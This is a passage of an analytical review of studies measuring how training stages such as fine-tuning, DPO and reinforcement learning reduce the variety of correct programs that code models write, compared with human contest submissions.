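Pass@k training can still produce variety among correct programs as a side effect. Le Bronnec and colleagues describe a version that gives a sample credit only if removing it would turn the group's success into failure. When a group contains two or more correct programs, none of them earns credit, whereas in ordinary training every correct copy does. A common program that already succeeds several times per group therefore gains little, which weakens the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe. A model that is always correct maximizes both objectives, so any difference in variety comes from the path that training takes.

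### Predictions that experiments can check

Comparing models saved before and after reinforcement learning provides the clearest test. If rewards are equal and training reaches the KL-regularised optimum, variety among correct programs should stay the same. If the feedback and sampling effects dominate, variety should fall, and keep falling as training continues. The comparison should use the same number of correct programs from each model. In the example above, ten draws yield an average of 5.5 correct programs before training and ten afterwards, so the count of distinct correct programs could rise even as the ratio between them worsened.

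Researchers can test the account of supervised fine-tuning by changing the number and variety of teachers but not the training method. For preference tuning, anyone with access to a model's weights can measure whether DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. The typicality hypothesis is harder to test separately because the results of DPO on human judgements reflect both the raters' tastes and the loss function. A useful experiment would be to train the same starting model once on preferences between working programs and once on unit tests.

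Sample size limits all of these tests. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt. A set of that size contains B about 18% of the time if the ratio of A to B is 82:1, and about 3% of the time if it is 580:1. Averages over many problems can reveal this difference, but for any one problem, a set drawn at either ratio will usually contain only A and look like complete collapse, even though the model can still produce B.

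## Counts of distinct solutions in model output and in human code

Judging whether a set of suggestions is too narrow requires knowing how many ways there are to solve the problem. Programming contests provide an estimate, because many people solve the same problem and automatic tests show which of their programs work. Several research groups have compared these programs with samples from models, and all found less variety in the models' correct programs.

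### Easy problems and early models

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) made an early comparison of human and model code in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, using 100 of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. For each problem, they took 20 correct Python programs by people and at least 20 by GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. They avoided harder problems because models solved them less than 10% of the time in a trial, so collecting 20 correct programs would have cost too much.

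A plagiarism detector found no overlap between the human programs on any problem, but very high overlap between the models' programs. In one pair by GPT-4, the detector matched almost four fifths of each program, and the two differed mainly in names such as `last_year_count` and `prev_count`. The lack of overlap between human programs is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because people working separately rarely write the same text even when they use the same algorithm. Wu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-3.5 label each program's algorithms from a short list that included sorting, recursion and dynamic programming. The models' programs shared more labels than the human programs, which suggests less algorithmic diversity, although such broad categories miss many differences.

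GPT-4's programs were also more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and they ran faster. Claude 3 Sonnet's programs also covered a narrow range but were less efficient than the human ones, so a narrow range does not necessarily mean that a model has settled on the best solution.

Lee and colleagues counted algorithms directly, using problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. Their model judge sorted the correct programs into groups, and they used the group sizes to compute an effective number of algorithms. This number equals the Vendi score when every similarity is either 0 or 1.

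| Problems | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, introductory | 2.08 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| AtCoder, interview level | 2.82 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Codeforces, introductory | 2.31 | 1.38 | 1.72 |
| Codeforces, interview level | 2.20 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Codeforces, competition level | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.58 |

A model that used one algorithm 95% of the time and a second one 5% of the time would score 1.22. About 60% of its sets of ten suggestions would contain only the first algorithm. GPT-4o solved more problems than DeepSeek-Coder in every row, but its correct programs were less varied. Lee and colleagues drew 20 programs per problem from GPT-4o and 100 from DeepSeek-Coder. Small samples lower this score slightly, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

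Lee and colleagues read the human solutions to introductory problems and found that most used the same algorithm. Some of the similarity among a model's suggestions therefore comes from the task.

### A larger benchmark

Jangra and Muresan built DivAlgo to make this comparison at a larger scale and with newer models. They began with 11,690 contest problems and 4.36 million correct submissions, and kept only the C++ programs so that language differences would not affect the results. They removed duplicate problems, problems without a description, and problems with fewer than 20 correct C++ programs. This left 9,193 problems with an average of 176 correct programs each.

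Having commercial models compare every pair of programs would have been too expensive, so Jangra and Muresan first used an embedding and a dependency-graph measure to find programs that were far apart. Under each measure, they started from a central program and repeatedly added the program farthest from those already chosen. They also added five random programs, which brought the median to 19 candidates per problem. They then gave the three least similar pairs to two model judges, with a third to break ties. The finished benchmark has 7,623 problems, each with two human reference solutions that use different algorithms and a larger pool of human programs. The test set has 1,000 problems and 26,145 human programs, about 26 per problem.

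To score whole sets of programs, they trained the embedding further on 14,195 pairs that the judges labelled. They tested it on 700 other pairs against the majority verdict of six commercial models. The embedding reached an area under the curve of 0.727, compared with 0.686 before the further training and 0.5 for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge Lee and colleagues used, did about as well as the original embedding.

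A second check used 30 pairs of Python programs that other researchers had written by hand. With the trained embedding, the average similarity was 0.87 for pairs that behave the same way, such as a recursive and an iterative depth-first search, and 0.65 for pairs that work differently, such as quicksort and bubble sort. With the untrained embedding, the averages were 0.97 and 0.89. Training clearly helped distinguish the two kinds of pairs, but 30 pairs are too few to establish how well the measure works in general.

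### Where the figure of 31% comes from

Jangra and Muresan had 24 models each write 50 programs per test problem, sampled independently at temperature 0.8, and ran every program on 15 tests. The correct human programs had an average Vendi score of 14.27. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of any model, 4.84. That is 34% of the human score, but the paper's abstract gives about 31%.

The difference comes from the number of programs. Larger sets tend to have higher Vendi scores, and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced an average of 42.8 correct programs per problem, compared with 26.6 in the human pools. Jangra and Muresan therefore also scored random subsets of equal size, averaging 24.7 programs. On these, the model's programs scored 4.18, which is 31% of the human score of 13.29. The table shows the equal-size scores for six of the models.

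| Model | Programs that pass | Programs per subset | Model's score | Human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.9% | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.8% | 24.7 | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 21.9 | 4.32 | 11.29 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25.8% | 19.5 | 3.22 | 9.37 | 34% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.5% | 10.9 | 3.13 | 5.07 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.9% | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

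The ratio is not a reliable way to rank the models. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest, comes closest to people because it solved only 49 of the 1,000 problems more than once, and usually wrote few correct programs for those. In sets of about eight programs, people can't show much more variety than a model.

The ratio also depends on the measure. The average distance between two correct programs does not grow with the size of the set. By that average, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 47% of the human variety under the trained embedding and 21% under the dependency-graph measure. These results all show a large gap, but none supports a precise figure for its size.

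Most of the 24 models are small or old. The recent ones are the two Gemini models and four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. Sixteen models, including three versions of CodeLlama from 2023, passed the tests less than 20% of the time. The experiment used larger commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only as judges, so it does not measure how varied their programs are.

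Jangra and Muresan also compared how often people and models used each of the two reference solutions. Models tended to favour the solution that people used more often, with an average correlation of 0.695. This fits the prediction that likelihood training reproduces the proportions in its data. It does not show whether models exaggerate those proportions, because if people use a solution 70% of the time, a model that uses it 70% of the time and one that uses it 99% of the time can both contribute to a high correlation. The low Vendi scores are better evidence of exaggeration.

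### What changes the count

Larger models were not consistently more varied. Lee and colleagues compared compressed versions of DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. On introductory AtCoder problems, which both models usually solved, the effective number of algorithms was nearly the same, at 1.52 for the smaller model and 1.55 for the larger. On introductory Codeforces problems, it rose from 1.61 to 1.72 with the larger model.

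Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions lowered its score from 1.65 to 1.54 on introductory AtCoder problems but raised it from 1.35 to 1.58 on interview-level ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that this training favours a single direct answer to an easy problem and more exploration of a hard one. The increase may also partly reflect better accuracy, because the trained model solved more of the hard problems, and one or two correct programs for a problem can't show much variety.

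Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder 33B on 50 introductory problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.4. Algorithmic diversity among correct programs generally rose with temperature, but on Codeforces problems it dropped sharply at 1.4. Pass@10 peaked at about 1.0. A developer who tunes the temperature for pass@10 would therefore choose a lower temperature than the one that produces the most varied correct programs.

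Jangra and Muresan tested three models at different temperatures and with two ways of asking for variety. Verbalized sampling requests five solutions in a single prompt. Iterative prompting gives the model its earlier solutions to the problem and requires one that uses a fundamentally different approach. Both methods produced 50 programs per problem, in ten groups of five. The table gives equal-size Vendi scores and, in parentheses, the share of programs that passed the tests.

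| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 3.42 (76.9%) | 3.46 (44.9%) | 1.85 (33.5%) |
| Temperature 0.8 | 4.14 (76.8%) | 4.23 (44.7%) | 3.22 (31.4%) |
| Temperature 1.2 | 4.58 (76.4%) | 4.71 (43.3%) | 3.73 (27.6%) |
| Verbalized sampling | 7.45 (73.0%) | 5.79 (38.4%) | 3.60 (22.7%) |
| Iterative prompting | 8.83 (74.2%) | 6.18 (44.5%) | 4.16 (24.0%) |

For Gemma 4 31B, iterative prompting more than doubled the score and lowered correctness by less than three percentage points. Most of this model's lack of variety was therefore due to how the software sampled its programs, since the model could write other solutions when the prompt included its earlier ones. Phi-4 gained much less and lost about a quarter of its correct programs.

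Even the best result fell short of the human pools. For 412 problems, both people and Gemma 4 31B had at least 25 correct programs. In samples of 25 programs from each, iterative prompting reached 70.5% of the human score. The model solves these problems often, so the figure may not hold for harder ones.

Combining models increased variety less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues merged programs from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. On introductory Codeforces problems, the effective number of algorithms was 1.92, which was 0.20 above the best single model but below the 2.31 for human programs. On AtCoder problems, the gain was only 0.015. Jangra and Muresan pooled the programs of all 24 models and obtained a Vendi score of 6.69. The best single model on sets of the same size, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 4.32. At one point they compare the pooled score with Gemini 3.8 Flash's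 4.84, but that score comes from larger sets.

Pooling raised the score by about half, but Gemma 4 31B scored higher by itself with iterative prompting, at 8.83. Adding the varied programs of the other two models in the table raised the total to 9.53 but took three times as much generation. A second model adds little if it tends to use the same algorithm as the first, and the correlation with human popularity suggests that many models do.

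### Asking for a particular approach

An algorithm may be missing from a model's output because the model rarely uses it or because the model cannot write it. To distinguish these cases, Jangra and Muresan named an approach in the request. For one problem, the first request asked for a greedy algorithm with prefix sums, and the second for dynamic programming with a two-dimensional table. A model then labelled the resulting programs by general approach, technique and data structure.

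For each problem, they identified which of the two reference approaches a model used by default. Telling the model to use that approach raised the overlap in labels only slightly, from 91.5% to 93.8%. Telling it to use the other approach raised the overlap from 15.4% to 34.7%. The models could produce some of the rarer solutions on request, but most direct instructions still did not produce a correct program with the requested approach. Labelling errors could explain part of the shortfall.

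They also measured how often a group of ten programs included both reference approaches. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B.

| How the two reference solutions differ | Independent sampling | Iterative prompting | Approaches named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approach | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique only | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure only | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

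In two of the three rows, asking for something different worked better than naming both approaches, so this model did not need to be told the alternatives. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B did better when the request named the approaches. Every method did worst when only the data structure differed. That difference may matter to a developer, since the data structure can determine how much memory a program uses or how easy it is to extend.

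### Why ChatGPT's answers can look unstable

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) seems to contradict these results. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues sent ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems five times and concluded that it can return very different code for the same prompt. With GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, 76% of the problems in CodeContests, 51% in APPS and 48% in HumanEval had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) likewise found that repeated requests to ChatGPT at temperature 0.7 could produce programs that differed in correctness, complexity and security.

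Much of this instability came from errors. The average GPT-3.5 program passed 16% of the tests in CodeContests, 42% in APPS and 63% in HumanEval, and Ouyang and colleagues included the failing programs in their comparison. A single incorrect program can put a problem in the "no shared output" group. If each of five programs has an 80% chance of being correct, and incorrect ones crash on every test, all five will be correct for only 33% of problems. The other two thirds would have no shared output, even if all the correct programs were identical.

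Correct programs give the same output on a test with one right answer, so different outputs are evidence of mistakes and don't show whether the working programs varied. In HumanEval, 40% of problems had one program that passed every test and another that passed none.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the text of the programs, using the longest sequence of words that two programs share in the same order, and found an average similarity of 0.42 on HumanEval. This measure splits the text only at spaces and line breaks, so renaming the variables in a short function can halve the score. A comparison of syntax trees, which ignores names, gave a higher average of about 0.6.

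The studies are therefore compatible. ChatGPT could vary its wording and make different mistakes while its correct programs used few algorithms. Ouyang and colleagues did not examine the correct programs separately, so their results do not show whether those programs used few algorithms. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* draws the same distinction between wording and method in mathematics, where a model can describe one method in many ways.

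Their comparison of two models fits the evidence of narrowing. On CodeContests at temperature 1, GPT-4's programs were more alike than GPT-3.5's in both text (similarity of 0.61 against 0.22) and structure (0.78 against 0.33). GPT-4 passed slightly fewer tests, so higher correctness does not explain the greater similarity.

The study also shows that a temperature of zero does not always produce identical completions. Five completions from one request to GPT-3.5 were identical, but five separate requests produced different programs, with an average text similarity of 0.61. Researchers have suggested that these differences come from rounding errors in parallel computation and from the way some models route tokens through different parts of the network.

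In the study, five completions from one request at temperature 1 had a structural similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.33 for five separate requests. But text similarity was about the same for both, and in both cases two programs agreed on only 27% of test outputs on average. Independent sampling should give similar results either way, so the 0.98 is probably a measurement error, which makes it poor evidence that completions from one request are near-identical.

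### Is a crowd the right yardstick?

The human programs in these comparisons come from many people, while each model is a single source. One programmer who solved the same problem 26 times might also repeat a favourite method. None of these studies tested that, so they do not show that a model is more repetitive than an individual person.

Comparing a model with a crowd of human programmers is still reasonable for two reasons. The crowd's solutions show which working alternatives a developer misses when all ten suggestions are alike. Likelihood training also aims to match the distribution of the training data, so a model that learned from many people but writes like one person has lost some of that data's variety. This second reason assumes that the contest submissions resemble the training data, which is difficult to check because most model developers do not publish theirs.

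Comparing a crowd of people with a crowd of models would be fairer to the models. The closest available test is Jangra and Muresan's pool of 24 models, which scored 6.69, about half the human score. But these models are less independent of one another than 24 people would be, since several belong to the same family and many were probably trained on the same public code.

Personal style may also inflate the human scores. Contest programmers often have their own shortcuts, templates and ways of reading input, and an imperfect similarity measure can mistake these for algorithmic differences. Lee and colleagues found that people used the equivalent of two to three algorithms per problem, far fewer than a Vendi score of 14.27 might suggest. The two studies used different problems and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but people are unlikely to have used 14 different algorithms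 for a typical contest problem. Scoring human programs that all use the same algorithm would show how much of the 14.27 comes from style.

DivAlgo's pools contain about 26 human programs per problem, out of an average of 176 available, and the paper does not clearly explain how Jangra and Muresan chose them. If the pools include the programs they selected for being far apart, the human score is too high. A random sample of human programs would avoid this problem.

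The two studies agree better after subtracting 1, the minimum, from each score, which leaves only the variety beyond a single algorithm. By this measure, GPT-4o had 18% to 35% as much variety as people in the five groups of problems listed earlier from Lee and colleagues, but only 9% in a sixth group, 41 competition-level AtCoder problems that it rarely solved. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 26% as much as people in DivAlgo. This agreement makes it less likely that the gap is an artefact of one similarity measure, although personal style could affect both.

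The gap is less certain in everyday programming. Contest problems are self-contained, and many have several well-known solutions. DivAlgo also selected problems for which judges had found two different human algorithms. A request to finish a line or call a library function may have only one sensible answer. Larger everyday tasks involve choices that contests rarely test, such as which library to use or how to divide a program into parts, and these counts don't show how varied a model's suggestions are on such tasks.

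## Comparisons of the same model before and after each training stage

Counts of distinct solutions show that models use fewer algorithms than people do, but not when in training the variety disappears. Finding that out requires copies of one model saved after each training stage, such as those of Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from 13 of them, each with about seven billion parameters. They drew 16 outputs per prompt across 15 tasks, all at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

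Three of the tasks involve code. In HumanEval and MBPP, both collections of short Python exercises, the model writes programs. In CRUXEval, it predicts the output of a given program, which tests reading code rather than writing it. The other 12 tasks include summaries, mathematics problems, stories and questions about contested values.

One of the 13 models is the base model, and the rest belong to three lines of training:

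- The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through supervised fine-tuning on answers from two teachers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages with different data. Its fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
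- The RL-Zero line consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture. Two of the six trained for longer.

The main measure of variety is the average distance between the embeddings of two outputs for the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning first, so the measure covers only the final answers.

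### Where the variety disappears

The table gives the variety that remained after each stage, as a share of the base model's.

| Model | All 15 tasks | HumanEval | MBPP | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after fine-tuning | 38% | 27% | 28% | 40% |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 20% | 29% | 32% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 38% | 28% | 31% | 38% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 62% | 27% | 38% | 91% |
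| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 23% | 25% | 28% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 34% | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| RL-Zero, average of six models | 93% | 105% | 94% | 103% |

Averaged over all tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38% at fine-tuning and another 23% at DPO. Since both lines used the same methods in the same order, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine where the loss occurs. They attribute the Think line's steep drop to its having only two teachers.

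For writing programs, however, the difference between the two lines nearly disappears. After fine-tuning, both had 27% of the base model's variety left on HumanEval, and they had 28% and 38% left on MBPP. The Instruct line's average differs because it includes tasks such as CRUXEval, where the line kept 91% until DPO. For a developer who wants varied programs, fine-tuning is therefore the first stage to examine in both lines.

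The Instruct line's 38% loss of variety is a net figure, because its training started from weights that had already been through the Think line's fine-tuning. That first round cut variety by 62%, and training on the broader data then restored some of it. The median recovery across tasks was 40% of the variety lost in the first round, but recovery ranged from 85% on CRUXEval to 14% on MBPP and 1% on HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to avoid fine-tuning on one or two teachers. Their embedding results for program writing give that advice little support, although a comparison of syntax trees, described below, gives it somewhat more.

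Most of the RL-Zero models hardly learned to write better programs, so the 93% of variety that RL-Zero kept is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. Training that barely changes what a model writes will also barely change its variety. The base model solved 23.9% of MBPP problems with one sample, and the six RL-Zero models solved between 24.1% and 25.4%. On HumanEval, five of the six stayed below 3%.

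Within the RL-Zero line, the model trained with code rewards retained an average of 88% of the base model's variety across all tasks, about the same as the model with general rewards (87%) but less than the model rewarded for following instructions (99%). On the three code tasks, the code-trained model retained 90% and the model with general rewards retained all of it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a reward for passing tests narrows the range of solutions more than a looser reward does. That is plausible, but the code-trained model's results varied widely by task. It retained 62% on CRUXEval and 82% on MBPP, and was more varied than the base model on HumanEval. There was also only one training run of each kind at each length.

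### Removed errors and real narrowing

All the figures so far include broken programs, so part of the loss may only reflect the removal of errors. To separate that part from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared the average distance over all outputs, $D_a$, with the average over those that passed the tests, $D_c$. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{post}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{post}}}.$$

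Real narrowing reportedly accounts for 38% of the loss of variety on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Judging by these figures, lost variety seems to matter least in programming.

The MBPP figure is probably wrong. According to the averages in the paper's appendix, $D_a$ fell by 0.202 between the base model and the final Think model, from 0.291 to 0.089, while $D_c$ fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. By this calculation, 65% of the variety lost on MBPP was among correct programs. The same calculation gives 62% for the final Instruct model. The remaining 38% came from removing errors, so the two shares may have been swapped in the text.

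The HumanEval figure follows from the averages but rests on very few programs. The paper reports two success rates for the base model on this task, 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. At 1.6%, the model wrote about 42 correct programs, spread over 23 problems, in 2,624 attempts. Measuring $D_c$ requires at least two correct programs for the same problem, so the base model's average may come from a dozen problems or fewer. Small changes in that average would greatly change the share attributed to real narrowing.

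Another weakness on both tasks is that the base model's $D_c$ covers only the problems it solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones, while the later models' $D_c$ covers many more. If harder problems allow more or fewer approaches than easy ones, $D_c$ will change even when no model has become narrower. Restricting the comparison to problems that both models solve at least twice would remove this bias.

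### The structure of correct programs

General text embeddings capture differences between programs only coarsely, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax trees of correct programs. The table gives the average distance between trees, from 0 (all subtrees shared) to 1 (none shared), and the success rates. The last row shows the RL-Zero model that trained longer on code rewards.

| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@16 | HumanEval tree distance | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@16 | MBPP tree distance |
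|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6% | 14.0% | 0.59 | 23.9% | 54.0% | 0.93 |
| Think, fine-tuning | 86.7% | 95.7% | 0.53 | 41.0% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| Think, DPO | 86.5% | 95.1% | 0.54 | 40.6% | 52.8% | 0.61 |
| Think, final | 87.7% | 95.7% | 0.53 | 44.1% | 58.0% | 0.59 |
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 63.4% | 96.3% | 0.59 | 32.3% | 54.8% | 0.68 |
| Instruct, DPO | 73.3% | 97.0% | 0.67 | 32.9% | 53.6% | 0.78 |
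| Instruct, final | 81.2% | 98.2% | 0.59 | 37.8% | 53.2% | 0.69 |
| RL-Zero, code, longer | 66.5% | 89.6% | 0.58 | 25.4% | 53.2% | 0.90 |

Karouzos and colleagues contrast the Think model's 0.53 with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but the first number comes from HumanEval and the second from MBPP. Within HumanEval, the distance fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. Within MBPP, it fell from 0.93 to 0.59 in the Think line and to 0.69 in the Instruct line. The MBPP results are more trustworthy because the base model solved enough of the problems to provide a proper starting point. MBPP also overlaps very little with the fine-tuning data, which matters because a model that has memorised a solution will tend to repeat it. For HumanEval, 22% of the test text also occurs in the Think line's fine-tuning data and 30% in the Instruct line's, counting runs of 13 tokens.

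On MBPP, fine-tuning again caused the largest loss of variety. The Instruct line's broader data reversed more of that loss by this measure than by the embedding, raising the distance from 0.53 to 0.68, 38% of the way back to the base model. This is the study's best evidence that more varied training answers lead to more varied programs, but it is indirect because the Instruct data differed in content as well as in the number of teachers.

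DPO increased the distance in all four comparisons, and reinforcement learning then reduced it in all four. The rise after DPO is surprising because theory gives several reasons for preference tuning to narrow a model's output. It may be partly stylistic, since a Python syntax tree contains docstrings and variable names, and Karouzos and colleagues do not describe replacing the names with placeholders. In the Instruct line, the embedding distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.098 to 0.059 at the same stage. The comparisons also do not test whether human raters favour typical code, because the preference pairs were built from the answers of stronger and weaker models and, in the Instruct line, partly from judgements by GPT models.

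The fall after reinforcement learning is easier to interpret, because success rates changed little at that stage and the two models solved mostly the same problems. The Instruct line fell from 0.78 to 0.69 on MBPP and from 0.67 to 0.59 on HumanEval, while the Think line fell by 0.02 and 0.01. This stage had no KL penalty, so the KL-regularised optimum, which would keep the proportions among equally rewarded programs, does not apply. The direction of the change fits Sinha and colleagues' equation, which predicts a gradual drift towards the more common program.

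Karouzos and colleagues also report the opposite effect, a small rise in variety when the Think line went through reinforcement learning. In the first table, variety on HumanEval rose from 20% to 28%. But among correct programs, variety measured with an embedding designed for code fell slightly, from 0.130 to 0.126. The rise therefore seems to come from wrong answers or from the text around the programs.

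The RL-Zero model in the last row of the table, trained with code rewards alone, reached 66.5% on HumanEval, close to the fine-tuned Instruct model's 63.4%. Its outputs as a whole were about four times as varied by embedding distance (0.439 against 0.112). Its correct programs, however, were less varied by embedding distance (0.071 against 0.109) and about equally varied by tree distance. It also solved fewer problems in 16 attempts. At similar accuracy, skipping fine-tuning and DPO did not produce a wider choice of working programs.

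### Suppressing the written reasoning

The Think models might give similar answers because their long reasoning always leads to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. If the reasoning caused the similarity, removing it should have made the answers more varied.

Switching off the final Think model's reasoning did not make its code more varied, and it made the code less accurate. The distance over all outputs fell from 0.117 to 0.060 on HumanEval and barely changed on MBPP (0.089 to 0.083). Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 55.6% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 23.9% on MBPP.

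Two results qualify this. Without reasoning, correct programs for MBPP became somewhat more varied in structure, with a tree distance of 0.68 instead of 0.59, still well below the base model's 0.93. Karouzos and colleagues state that variety did not recover on any task. This holds for code, but their own figures show that variety roughly doubled on summaries, rising from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles.

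They conclude that training builds the similarity into the model's weights, and that changes made when the model is used cannot fix it on their own. The first conclusion fits the code results, but the second goes too far. Removing the reasoning is only one such change, and an unusual one for a model trained to reason before answering. Another is to ask for a different approach each time, which more than doubled the variety of correct programs from Gemma 4 31B in Jangra and Muresan's experiment. Post-training may make rare solutions unlikely while leaving the model able to produce them.

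### What repeated attempts still gain

If a model's outputs are nearly the same, drawing more of them should solve few additional problems. This effect appears on MBPP, where going from one attempt to 16 raised the share of problems solved by 30 percentage points for the base model (from 23.9% to 54.0%) but by only 15 for the final Instruct model (from 37.8% to 53.2%). The Instruct line's post-training thus made a single suggestion much more reliable but did not increase the number of problems that 16 attempts could solve. The final Think model did better than both, solving 44.1% with one attempt and 58.0% with 16.

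On HumanEval, the final Think model scores higher than the final Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct is already ahead with five (96.2% to 95.0%) and leads by more with 16 (98.2% to 95.7%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Think model's narrower output, which makes additional samples repeat earlier ones.

The explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is slight. The lead at 16 attempts is four problems out of 164, and MBPP shows no such reversal. On HumanEval, Think is the less varied model by tree distance among correct programs, but Instruct is less varied by embedding distance over all outputs. Overlap with the training data could also contribute, since more of HumanEval appears in the Instruct line's fine-tuning data. A model can also fail repeatedly on a few problems because it cannot solve them, however varied its attempts.

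Majority voting is another way to evaluate a model. It samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one, without running tests. Voting helps when correct answers agree and wrong answers vary. If a model answers correctly on 40% of single attempts, the right answer usually wins the vote when the other 60% is spread over many wrong answers, but usually loses when the other 60% is the same wrong answer.

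On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of variety, because a model that is already right 93% of the time has little room to improve. The Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics give a fairer comparison, because both had an accuracy of about 49% on a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

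CRUXEval makes the same comparison possible for code, because each question has one short answer and the base and final models had similar accuracy.

| Model | One answer | Majority of 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.4% | 36.0% | 61.0% |
| Think, final | 15.8% | 29.4% | 65.5% |
| Instruct, final | 18.0% | 21.0% | 76.2% |

The gain from voting was 20 points for the base model, 14 for Think and 3 for Instruct, and their variety on this task followed the same order. Yet the Instruct model gave at least one correct answer to more questions than either of the others. It often found the right answer but gave a particular wrong answer more often. A system that chooses by voting can therefore do worse when a model's errors become less scattered, even though scattered errors are useless to a person reading the answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions,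 voting lowered every model's accuracy because the misconception was often the most frequent answer.

### Programs without a single right answer

HumanEval and MBPP specify what a program must do, so correct solutions can differ only in how they do it. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) instead studied requests that leave the purpose open. They took 108 competition problems and kept only the description of the input. One prompt describes sets of four real numbers and asks for a function that processes them. The example values look like latitudes and longitudes, so a program might compute the distance between two places, but one that adds the four numbers is equally acceptable.

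For each prompt they drew 32 programs from each model and ran them on at least ten test inputs. A program counts as valid if it runs on all of them without an error and always produces some output. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every input. Effective semantic diversity is the number of distinct behaviours among the valid programs, divided by the number of programs drawn:

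$$\text{effective semantic diversity} = \frac{\text{distinct behaviours among valid programs}}{32}.$$

This measure needs no model judge or embedding, and broken programs cannot raise it. But it measures differences in output, not the algorithmic diversity measured elsewhere. Quicksort and bubble sort count as duplicates because they return the same list, while a program that computes a mean and one that computes a median count as different. The quality threshold is also low, since a function that returns 0 for every input is valid.

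The main comparisons cover models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They include the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 families, whose developers released separate versions after fine-tuning and after DPO. Shypula and colleagues compared models with the same base and size, using three kinds of prompt. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values above 0.8 as large.

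Every kind of post-training raised effective semantic diversity above the base model's. Models trained with preference tuning or reinforcement learning also scored higher than fine-tuned ones (d = 0.77). The difference was small and not statistically significant for DPO alone (0.39), but very large for models with reinforcement learning (2.49). By the usual measures, however, the preference-tuned and reinforcement learning models appeared less diverse than the fine-tuned ones, with more similar wording, syntax trees and embeddings.

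Preference-tuned models produced more distinct programs than fine-tuned models because they wrote many more valid ones. When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, those from preference-tuned models included more behavioural duplicates (d = −1.31 overall and −3.12 for models trained with reinforcement learning).

Both results can be true. Suppose that two models each write ten programs. The fine-tuned model writes four valid programs, each with a different behaviour, and six broken ones. The preference-tuned model writes nine valid programs, but three repeat the behaviour of others, leaving six different behaviours. The second set has more duplicates but gives a developer six working ideas instead of four. This is an advantage if the developer asked for ideas and can easily discard the broken programs.

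The large effect for reinforcement learning comes from only nine comparisons, with three Tülu 3 models tested under three prompts each. These models had gone through DPO before reinforcement learning, so their difference from fine-tuned models reflects both stages. Comparing them with their DPO versions isolates the last stage. In that comparison, reinforcement learning did not significantly change the number of distinct valid behaviours (d = −0.14), but wording and syntax became more alike. In another experiment, Shypula and colleagues required every program to output a list of fewer than a thousand integers, and the DPO models produced significantly more distinct behaviours than the models with reinforcement learning (d = −0.44). Most of the benefit in this family apparently came by the end of DPO.

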